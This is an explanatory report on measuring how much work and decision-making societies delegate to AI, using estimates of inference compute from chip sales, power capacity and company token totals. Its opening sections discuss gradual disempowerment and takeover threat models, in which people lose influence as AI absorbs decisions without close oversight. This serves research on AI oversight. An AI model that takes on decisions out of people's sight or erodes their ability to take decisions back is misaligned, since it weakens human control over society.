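# Aggregate inference compute as a measure of how much work societies delegate to AI

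## What inference is and why its volume might track delegated work

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini needs computation for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training a given version of a model eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as the model is in use, whether a student is asking a question, a search engine is writing a summary above its results, or a program is sorting a company's mail unattended overnight. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), a paper on business uses of AI, inference has become the dominant cost of AI in deployment.

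Aggregate inference compute is the total computation used to run AI models in a country, or the world, over some period. Some economists and policy researchers would like regular statistics on AI use, like those on electricity. Part of the appeal is that, if models increasingly do things people used to do, the total might show how much work, and perhaps how much decision-making, a society has delegated to AI.

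### Tokens, FLOP and agents

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that in English average about three quarters of a word. Models that handle images and sound split those into tokens too. To answer a question, the model processes the question's tokens, computes which token should come next, adds it to the text, and repeats. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. Companies that sell access to models usually charge per million tokens, which is why Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) likened tokens to the units on an electricity meter.

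Generating a token takes arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule is two FLOP per token for every parameter the model uses, one to multiply and one to add, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion FLOP to write it. Specialised chips do this arithmetic, and the same kinds of chip are used for training and inference. Because the chips differ in speed, the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* data, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s because its peak rate of 8-bit operations is that many times higher.

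Training and inference are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Developers use models to write text for training other models. Generating that text is physically inference, but Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, count it with training and research because the output goes into building a model rather than to a user. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that systems that keep learning while in use blur the line further, and that it is often unclear where one run of inference stops and the next begins. Unclear boundaries between runs matter a good deal to a regulator who wants to cap the computation in a single run, but much less for a monthly total, which doesn't have to be divided into runs.

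An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input. The model writes an instruction for a tool, such as to search a folder or run a program, adds the result to the text it is working from, and repeats this for tens to thousands of steps. One sentence from a person can set off hours of inference. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made a request that the company estimated would take a person more than an hour. By June, users at the 99th percentile within OpenAI were running more than 60 hours of work a day on its coding agent, Codex, spread over several agents at once.

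Agents are the best reason to think that inference volume and delegation might rise together. In an ordinary chat, a person reads more or less everything the model writes, so reading speed limits how many tokens one person can use. If agents do 60 hours of work for someone in a day, that person can't follow all of it, so some of it must happen without them watching.

### Why a slow process needs a running measure

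The question matters most for gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. This can happen without any AI seizing power. A firm lets software screen its applicants and a ministry lets it handle case files, each for sensible reasons, and after enough such steps people have little say in how society develops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout, and could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, told a group of Nobel laureates that in 2026 people were "voluntarily handing over control to AI, with no escape required".

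People can watch for a sudden takeover by testing a model before release or monitoring for a break-in, but gradual disempowerment has no single moment to detect. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. He says the trend is what matters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues much the same about armed forces, where commanders might cede authority before anyone detected the loss, and suggests methods resembling time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies.

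A series that tracks delegated work has to start early, because later values mean little without earlier ones to compare them with. It may also have to start early because delegation could become irreversible. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, cite theories on which, past some threshold, the skills and institutions people would need to take decisions back no longer exist. They also note that there is no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human agency. Inference volume could fill part of that gap, mainly because companies already record much of it.

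### Work with AI, work by AI, and decisions left to AI

"Handing work to AI" can mean assistance, delegated work or delegated decisions, and an insurance company might use all three. When a claims handler asks a model to explain a clause in a policy and then writes her own assessment, the model is assisting her. When the company has a model transcribe and file ten thousand recorded phone calls overnight, that is delegated work, because no person does the task or goes over it afresh. When the company lets a model approve or refuse claims below a thousand dollars and nobody looks at the individual case, it is delegating decisions.

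The amount of inference a task uses bears little relation to what is at stake. Processing the transcripts takes about 20 million tokens, at two thousand per call, without deciding anything, while refusing a claim might take a few hundred tokens and leave a family with a bill to pay.

Job titles also don't reliably show which of these is happening. A handler who signs whatever the model proposes has in effect left the decision to the model. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "rubber-stamping" and proposes testing for it by sending the person examples that ought to be flagged and checking whether they flag them.

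### From chips to delegated work

An identity links the hardware to the quantity of interest:

**delegated work = chip capacity × share of capacity in use × share of that going to inference ÷ FLOP per token ÷ tokens per unit of work × share of the work that is useful × share done without a person deciding**

The first three factors give the FLOP used for inference. Dividing by FLOP per token gives the number of tokens, and dividing that by tokens per unit of work gives the amount of work. A convenient unit is one person's working day. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the related idea of "digital worker equivalents", the number of people it would take to do the same amount of a given task. The last two shares remove work that was of no use to anyone and assistance, meaning work in which a person still made the decisions.

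The numbers below are invented, and chosen only to be round.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity | 10²⁶ FLOP a day | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Share of capacity in use | 20% | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Share of that going to inference | 50% | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| FLOP per token | 10¹² | 10 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per working day of human work | 1 million | 10 million working days |
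| Share of the work that is useful | 50% | 5 million working days |
| Share done without a person deciding | 20% | 1 million working days |

In this made-up economy, AI does each day what a million people would do in a working day, with no person deciding. If a working day's worth of work takes two million tokens instead of one million, the answer halves. If the last share is 40% instead of 20%, the answer doubles, even though the computation is unchanged. An error in any factor changes the result proportionally, because the identity only multiplies and divides. If all seven factors are wrong by a factor of two and all push the result in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 128, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 7,800 to 128 million. Independent errors partly cancel, and seven of that typical size would combine to a factor of roughly six. Even an error of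 that size makes the result a poor basis for saying how much work a society has delegated.

Real estimates are no more precise. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* did most of this calculation for OpenAI in autumn 2025. It started from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, allocated 44% of them to inference, and assumed that the chips achieved 5 to 30% of their peak performance in use. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gave roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch cross-checked this against message counts and converted it into human working days, arriving at about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI could do at the time. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. The calculation also doesn't adjust for useless output or human supervision, so even a perfect version would measure AI work in general rather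 than delegated work.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels, because an error that stays the same proportion every year drops out of the growth rate. The growth rate is also what matters for detecting a gradual process. But it will be wrong if a factor changes while the estimate holds it fixed. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that chips' capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Anyone who tracked raw capacity and held the other factors fixed would have underestimated the growth in agent capacity by a factor of nearly 1.8. The last share in the identity could change just as easily, as people stop checking work they used to check, and data-centre measurements would not show it.

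### Why people want to count it all the same

Inference needs chips and electricity, which are hard to hide on a large scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the properties that made computing power a convenient proxy for what AI models can do: it is quantifiable and detectable, suppliers can deny people access to it, and few companies make the chips. That list concerned training, but much of it applies to inference too. Detectability carries over poorly, because an outsider can know that a chip exists without knowing what it is running. Korinek and McKelvey call the division between training and inference "largely unobserved" and, lacking data, assume an even split.

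Inference is also continuous, and AI companies already meter it, while surveys give a much coarser picture. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites a US Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of firms said in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. That figure counts a firm where one employee asked one question the same as a firm with agents running day and night. *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. Providers would report usage in a common token-based unit, broken down by industry and region. A jump in usage in legal services, for example, might give early warning of a change in the demand for lawyers.

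Many people use AI free of charge, and a measure based on revenue leaves out that use. Korinek and McKelvey start from computation instead, so their estimates include free use however the company makes its money. This is a considerable advantage for studying human influence, because a person who lets a free chatbot settle a question has delegated it just as much as a paying customer has.

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale at which people are adopting AI. Google has a commercial interest in selling tokens, but the claim is modest, and token counts probably measure adoption better than anything else. Delegation is harder to infer from them. The closest precedent for trying is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes tracking how AI companies divide their computation. If a company's internal inference grows relative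 to its inference for customers, that could suggest AI is taking over more of the research. The comparison with customers' use is meant to separate automation from the company's overall growth, and any national figure would need a similar precaution. The paper lists this metric only as evidence of the extent of automation, not of how well people oversee the automated work.

The main doubt about this measure is that the volume of inference doesn't show how much authority people have handed to AI. The LessWrong post on measuring disempowerment objects that many proposed metrics fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all of their code, token counts will be enormous, but programmers may still be getting exactly the software they wanted.

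The opposite case is more worrying, because people can lose influence without any rise in delegated work. Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which AI casts no vote but shapes the options people see. Suppose a model cuts 300 job applications to three and a manager picks one. Because the manager made the decision, an analyst could reasonably enter zero for the last share in the identity, even though nobody read the other 297 applications. Correcting that entry would take evidence from the workplace, not more accurate token counts. The LessWrong post suggests supplementing adoption figures with studies such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job.

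## Estimating inference from chips and electricity

Outsiders know chip capacity better than any other factor in the identity, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. The count leaves out smaller makers, but Epoch AI says these five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. It is much harder to establish how busy the chips are, how much of their time goes to inference and how much arithmetic each token takes.

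### From chips and gigawatts to computing capacity

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because chips must first be built into servers and installed in data centres with enough power. There is little good data on how long this takes. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if it takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The difference is this large because sales are growing so fast.

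If a company doesn't disclose how many chips it uses, the number can be estimated from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI has reported that the data centres it uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates chip numbers from these figures. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations, so it needs only about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, the estimate assumes that the chips added each year resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at around that time. On that assumption, 1.9 gigawatts can power about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

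Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads as well as the computers. If they do, the power left for computing is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the price of renting chips. That gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close enough to the first estimate to suggest that it is about right.

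Electricity is a poor measure of growth, however, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Power is more useful for conveying scale. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

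### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity available to five American developers at the end of 2025. The estimates combine capacity for research, training and inference. The five developers include Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are the AI labs inside Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
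|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

To get the intervals, the researchers give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draw from those ranges many times and report the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in choosing the ranges. SpaceXAI's estimate involves the least guesswork because most of the company's capacity is at two sites near Memphis, about which it has published a lot. Even so, the documentation gives a slightly different median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

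The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Its spending may have come late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper.

Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, but it is hard to work out how much of them their AI labs get. For Google, Epoch AI starts from about 5 million H100-equivalents, assumes that 69% were running and allocates 46% of those to DeepMind. For Meta, it estimates the lab's share at between 33% and 80%, a range it calls "pretty rough".

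The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Epoch AI had similarly concluded in May 2026, from more tentative figures, that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity and OpenAI alone 10 to 15%.

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But they rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Some chips are hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and counting those chips as OpenAI's could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

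There is no full breakdown of the capacity that the five developers don't use. Smaller developers use some of it, as do companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some goes to image and video generation, biology and robotics. The largest known use is probably ranking. Meta uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and in mid-2025 industry analysts estimated off-hand on a podcast that these models used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Google's advertising business has similar revenue, so its ranking systems may need a similar amount of compute.

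Running a ranking model is inference, but it produces no text, so the usual token counts leave it out. This omission matters for studying human influence, because Meta's systems make trillions of recommendations a day, which shape what a huge number of people read and watch. An estimate based on chips includes these systems, but it can't show what share of the total they account for.

### How busy the chips are

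These figures all describe capacity. A developer may rent a chip and leave it idle for part of the day, and Epoch AI does not model utilisation.

The evidence on idle time conflicts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that on-demand rentals had sold out. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. But TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covers a report by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, that put average GPU utilisation at 5%. Both could be right, because customers who fear a shortage may keep chips they aren't using. However, Cast AI benefits commercially if its customers believe they are wasting money, and its figure is weak evidence about large developers' own fleets.

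China publishes an official utilization rate for its computing facilities, but Xinhua's English name for it is misleading. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) put the "overall utilization rate" at 71.4% at the end of June. In Chinese, Xinhua (2026) used the term 上架率, which Beijing Municipal Government's glossary for data-centre policy, *名词解释*, defines as racks in use divided by total racks. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) uses the more accurate "rack utilization rate". A rack whose chips are idle most of the day can count as much as one working at full speed. The rate also covers computing facilities of every kind, including those without AI chips.

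The Chinese capacity figure is more informative. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the 2,185 EFLOPS are at 16-bit precision, up 177% in a year. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate, so on paper China's total equals about 2.2 million H100s. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that the total had grown to 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, and *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) gives the government's 2030 target as 9,800. The industry ministry announced in September that it now monitors computing power nationwide, so it may know much more about how busy the chips are than can be learned from these totals.

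### Telling inference from training

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computation for research and development in 2025, half of its total spending on computation. From this, Epoch AI infers that OpenAI also divided its chips roughly evenly between research and serving users. In 2024 a larger share went to research. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. Spending is an imperfect guide to how chips are divided because a dollar buys a different amount of computation on old chips than on new ones.

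The evidence is worse for whole countries. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from a research institute under China's industry ministry, puts training at over 70% of current demand for AI computing and forecasts that inference will exceed 70% in the future. But one of its footnotes cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that inference would already make up 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and neither comes from measuring what chips were doing. Choosing one over the other would change an estimate of Chinese inference by a factor of more than two.

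Satellite images and power connections can show how large a data centre is and roughly when it opened, but not what its chips are running. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two sites near Memphis, to Anthropic. About 280,000 H100-equivalents got a new user and may have switched from mostly training to mostly inference, or the reverse, with no change to the building or the chips.

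A detailed record of a site's power use would help more. A large training run synchronises thousands of chips, so their power demand tends to rise and fall together within seconds. Inference for human users follows the hours when people are awake and working. Anthropic has lowered its users' quotas at peak times, which suggests that the daily cycle is strong. An outsider with such a record could perhaps recognise a site that ran only one giant training run.

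Most sites would probably be harder to read. An operator can fill the quiet hours with research, which flattens the daily cycle, and agents that work overnight flatten it further. Batteries can smooth out the faster swings. Even a perfect power record wouldn't show whether a model was answering a customer or writing training text for another model. The people who can tell are those who schedule the work, meaning the developers and, for some of it, the cloud providers that rent them chips.

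### From arithmetic to tokens

The rule of two FLOP per parameter applies only to the parameters a model uses for a given token, and many current models use only a small part of theirs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, so it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token. Applying the rule to all of its parameters would give 2 trillion, about thirty times too many.

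The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this part separately:

**attention FLOP per token = 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers**

The context length is the number of tokens the model looks back over. The model repeats the step for every head in every layer, and dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers it keeps for each earlier token. In Kimi K2.6 both lists have 128 numbers, and there are 64 heads and 61 layers. At a context of 8,000 tokens, attention takes about 16 billion FLOP, a quarter of the 64 billion for the parameters. At 128,000 tokens it takes about 256 billion, four times as much as the parameters. These figures are for reading; when Kimi writes, it uses a variant of the calculation that saves memory but needs roughly four times as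 much arithmetic for attention.

The main source of uncertainty in the final estimate is model size, because OpenAI and other developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter counts. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If half of this capacity went to inference, the ranges that Epoch's digital-worker estimate used for chip performance and FLOP per token would give between 12 trillion and 450 trillion tokens a day. The true figure is probably well inside these extremes. Almost none of the spread comes from the chip count, whose 90% interval spans less than a factor of two.

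### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI has also modelled inference in much more detail to estimate how many tokens per second existing chips could produce. The model assumes that every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 runs only Kimi K2.6. That is 3.4 million chips in racks of 72, with about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Reading a prompt and writing an answer place different demands on the hardware. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. A GB200 rack can read an 8,000-token prompt in about a millisecond. The rack stores the results in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token.

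A model generates text one token at a time, and memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds, during which most of the chips' capacity for arithmetic goes unused. This is a large part of why chips doing inference fall so far short of their peak FLOP.

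Operators get around this by serving many users together, because one fetch of the parameters serves them all. In theory, writing 1,000 tokens each takes 868 milliseconds for one user and about 918 for a hundred. Each extra user adds about half a millisecond because the rack also has to fetch that user's cache. Operators can also read one group's prompts while writing another group's answers, which keeps the arithmetic units and the memory busy at the same time. Memory is then the limit up to about 870 users per rack, after which arithmetic becomes the limit. Having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

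Real systems are slower than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version that appears to share the same architecture. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a 5-millisecond delay at each step. These adjustments lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000-token prompts from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

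The table gives the result for all 3.4 million chips. The last column adds the input tokens, which follow from the length of each request.

| Request | Output tokens a second | Input and output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 500 million | about 65 billion |

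Output falls by a factor of 40 from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because the chips have to process more input. The longest requests have 128 input tokens for every output token, compared with 8 in the shortest. Input and output tokens combined fall by less than a factor of three. This smaller drop comes from the extra arithmetic for attention and the larger caches that the chips have to fetch.

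The shortest requests resemble general use. Coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. As agents spread, the same chips will therefore generate fewer tokens, even if they do more of people's work. The figure for the longest requests may somewhat understate how many tokens chips can generate for agents, because the model treats every request as new. An agent that returns to the same files can often reuse a stored cache.

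### Why capacity isn't volume

For a fixed model and request length, Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, the same rate as the world's total arithmetic capacity. Memory speed is growing faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, so arithmetic is the constraint in the long run. Demand seems to be growing by a factor of about 10 a year, judging by published token totals.

Those two rates can't both continue for long if models stay the same size. If use started at a tenth of capacity, it would reach the limit in a little over two years. But as small models improve, people can switch to them for tasks that used to need a large one, and the same chips then serve many more tokens. Epoch thinks this has arguably made the rapid growth in tokens possible so far. Estimating the growth in use from the growth in capacity would have missed most of the increase.

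Capacity sets an upper limit on inference volume. The limit is firm in FLOP, because chips can't exceed their peak speed. A limit in tokens holds only for a given model and request length, since the same chips can process more tokens with smaller models. Actual volume can be far below the limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second in total. If that includes input, it is 3 to 8% of what the 3.4 million chips in Epoch's model could handle.

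The missing 92% or more could be idle, or busy with training and ranking. Leading closed models could also need far more computation per token than Kimi K2.6, or the estimate of 5 billion could leave out a lot of use. Chip sales and power figures would look the same whether AI is doing much less work than its hardware would imply, because chips are idle, or more than anyone has counted, because the estimate is too low.

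A shortage of chips would narrow the range. Operators have little reason to leave chips idle when customers are waiting for them, so capacity becomes a better guide to total computation, though still not to how much of it is inference. Rising rental prices suggest that the market moved toward a shortage in early 2026. With plenty of spare chips, use could double without anyone installing more.

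## Token totals published by companies and by China

A company's published token total replaces the first four factors in the identity, so nobody has to estimate them. But companies choose what to include in a total and when to announce one, and they rarely explain either choice.

### What companies have published

Google's public figures go back to 2024. In May 2026 Pichai said the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", apparently meaning all of its products and services. The figure was about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, by the investor Tunguz, gives two more figures for 2025, 980 trillion in July and 1,300 trillion that autumn.

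OpenAI's totals cover its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives a figure of more than 15 billion tokens a minute for this interface in April 2026. It also gives more than 22 billion a minute for Google's interface in the second quarter, and 180 trillion a day for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Doubao. Some older figures come from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article in a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE) newsletter. The table converts all figures to tokens a day, counting a month as 30 days.

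| Company | What the total covers | Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All products | May 2024 | 0.3 trillion |
| Google | All products | May 2025 | 16 trillion |
| Google | All products | July 2025 | 33 trillion |
| Google | All products | Autumn 2025 | 43 trillion |
| Google | All products | May 2026 | 107 trillion |
| Google | Developer interface | Late 2025 | 14 trillion |
| Google | Developer interface | May 2026 | 27 trillion |
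| Google | Developer interface | Second-quarter results, 2026 | 32 trillion |
| OpenAI | Developer interface | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion |
| OpenAI | Developer interface | April 2026 | 22 trillion |
| Microsoft | Not stated | First half of 2025 | 2.8 trillion |
| ByteDance | Not stated | June 2026 | 180 trillion |

The totals differ greatly in size but grew at similar rates. From late 2025 to spring 2026, the total for Google's interface roughly doubled, while those for OpenAI's interface and for all of Google's products grew about 2.5-fold, each over five to seven months. These increases equal roughly fourfold to sevenfold growth a year, slower than the tenfold that Epoch AI inferred from published totals.

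Growth is uneven over shorter periods. Google's monthly total rose by 500 trillion tokens between May and July 2025 but by only 320 trillion over the next three months, which led Tunguz to ask whether growth was slowing. By May 2026 the total had more than doubled again. A company with billions of users can raise its total quickly by adding an AI feature to an existing product, so a jump may reflect a product launch rather than anyone's decision to hand more work to AI.

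### One company, two totals

Google's token totals vary widely depending on what is counted. In May 2026, its interface handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. This narrow count covers only a defined core of use. The broad count for the same month, which covers all products and includes AI built into other products and services, was 107 trillion a day, almost four times as many.

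Google doesn't say what the other 80 trillion tokens a day were for. Some must have gone to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Some went to the Gemini app, which had more than 900 million. Google's own programmers probably used some too. Its internal AI tools for developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than 3 trillion by May.

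The broad count adds these uses together, though they have little in common. Someone who types three words into a search box and gets an AI summary hasn't delegated anything in the ordinary sense, although the summary may well shape what they believe. A programmer who leaves an agent to rewrite a program overnight has delegated several hours of work.

The narrow count is probably closer to delegated work, because calls to a developer interface come from software, and often nobody reads each reply. But it misses free chatbots, and very few customers can account for much of it. Pichai said that the top companies each process about 1 trillion tokens a day, so 27 companies of that size would match the entire count for Google's interface. More than 375 of Google's cloud customers each used over a trillion tokens in a year. Growth in a narrow count could therefore come from a few hundred firms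 automating heavily while most of the economy automates little.

Comparing a narrow count with a broad one gives misleading results. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day is more than three times the combined figure for Google's and OpenAI's interfaces, yet ByteDance's AI business had a tenth of OpenAI's annualised revenue. 虎嗅网 suggests that ByteDance's figure is a broad count. If so, it should be compared with Google's broad count of 107 trillion, which it exceeds by a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's 22 trillion excludes ChatGPT, and 虎嗅网 notes that comparable broad figures are missing for OpenAI, Anthropic and the United States as a whole. China may have overtaken the US in token use, as some claim, but there isn't enough data here to establish that.

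Adding up the token totals companies publish cannot give a world total either. Moonshot has been seeking to sell its Kimi models through Amazon's cloud in return for a share of the revenue. If a developer in Germany used Kimi that way, both Moonshot and Amazon could count the same tokens. A statistician could assign those tokens to China, where the model comes from, to Germany, where the customer is, or to whichever country the data centre is in.

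### What counts as a token

Two totals with the same scope can still differ in which tokens they include, and the largest ambiguity is whether they include input. Requests usually contain far more input than output, so a total that covers only output would be a small fraction of one that covers both. Google describes its tokens as "processed", which suggests that it counts both.

Repeated input matters even more for agents. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so at each step the agent's software sends it the whole working text again, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of text and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps. It ends up with 60,000 tokens of distinct text, but the model has received about 1.7 million tokens of input. With 200 steps, the distinct text comes to 210,000 tokens and the input to about 22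 million.

In the first case, counting every token received gives a total 29 times as high as counting each piece of text once. In the second, the total is over 100 times as high. Most of the repeated input costs the provider little because it is cached. A provider could reasonably include the repeated tokens or leave them out. If it includes them, its total will rise far faster than the amount of work done when usage shifts from short tasks to long ones.

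Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often see little of this text, but providers generally charge for it as output. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer, it produces eleven times as many tokens as the answer alone. Switching reasoning on by default would raise a provider's total even if its users asked the same questions.

Language makes a smaller difference. Each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报 (2026), says a Chinese character is usually one or two tokens and an English word usually one. A 300-word English passage comes to roughly 500 characters in Chinese, so by this rule it takes 300 tokens in English and between 500 and 1,000 in Chinese. Tokenisers designed for Chinese reduce the difference because they can treat a common two-character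 word as one token. Language might therefore explain a twofold difference between Chinese and American totals, but hardly a tenfold one.

Video can distort a total far more. According to *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, an everyday chatbot question uses about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent that runs all day uses 7 million, and a 90-second episode of AI-made drama uses between 5 and 10 million. The table shows what ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day would amount to if they all went to one of these uses.

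| Use | Tokens each | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1,000 | 180 billion |
| Coding agents running all day | 7 million | 26 million |
| 90-second drama episodes | 5–10 million | 18–36 million |

Ordinary users making short clips could also account for the whole total. If 150 million people each made 30 seconds of video a day, they would make 4.5 billion seconds, and 180 trillion tokens would allow 40,000 per second of video. The drama figures imply 56,000 to 111,000 tokens per second, and at that rate between 54 and 108 million people would be enough. But a single clip should need fewer tokens per second than a finished episode, which probably also takes a script and many discarded shots.

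The number of tokens in each second of video depends on how the service defines a video token. If it counts one token for every 1,024 pixels in each frame, at 24 frames a second, then 1,280 by 720 video comes to 21,600 tokens a second and 1,920 by 1,080 video to 48,600. The claim assumes 40,000, which lies between the two, so its arithmetic is consistent with this definition.

It is less likely that 150 million people do this, because they would be making 1.25 million hours of video every day. People's Daily reports that China Unicom offers small businesses tokens from 1 yuan per million, and even at that price a year's video would cost about 66 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion). ByteDance's AI business had annualised revenue of about $4 billion, so most of the video would have to be free or even cheaper. Video could plausibly be a large part of ByteDance's total, but it is very unlikely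 to be all of it, because Doubao also answers questions and ByteDance sells models to other businesses.

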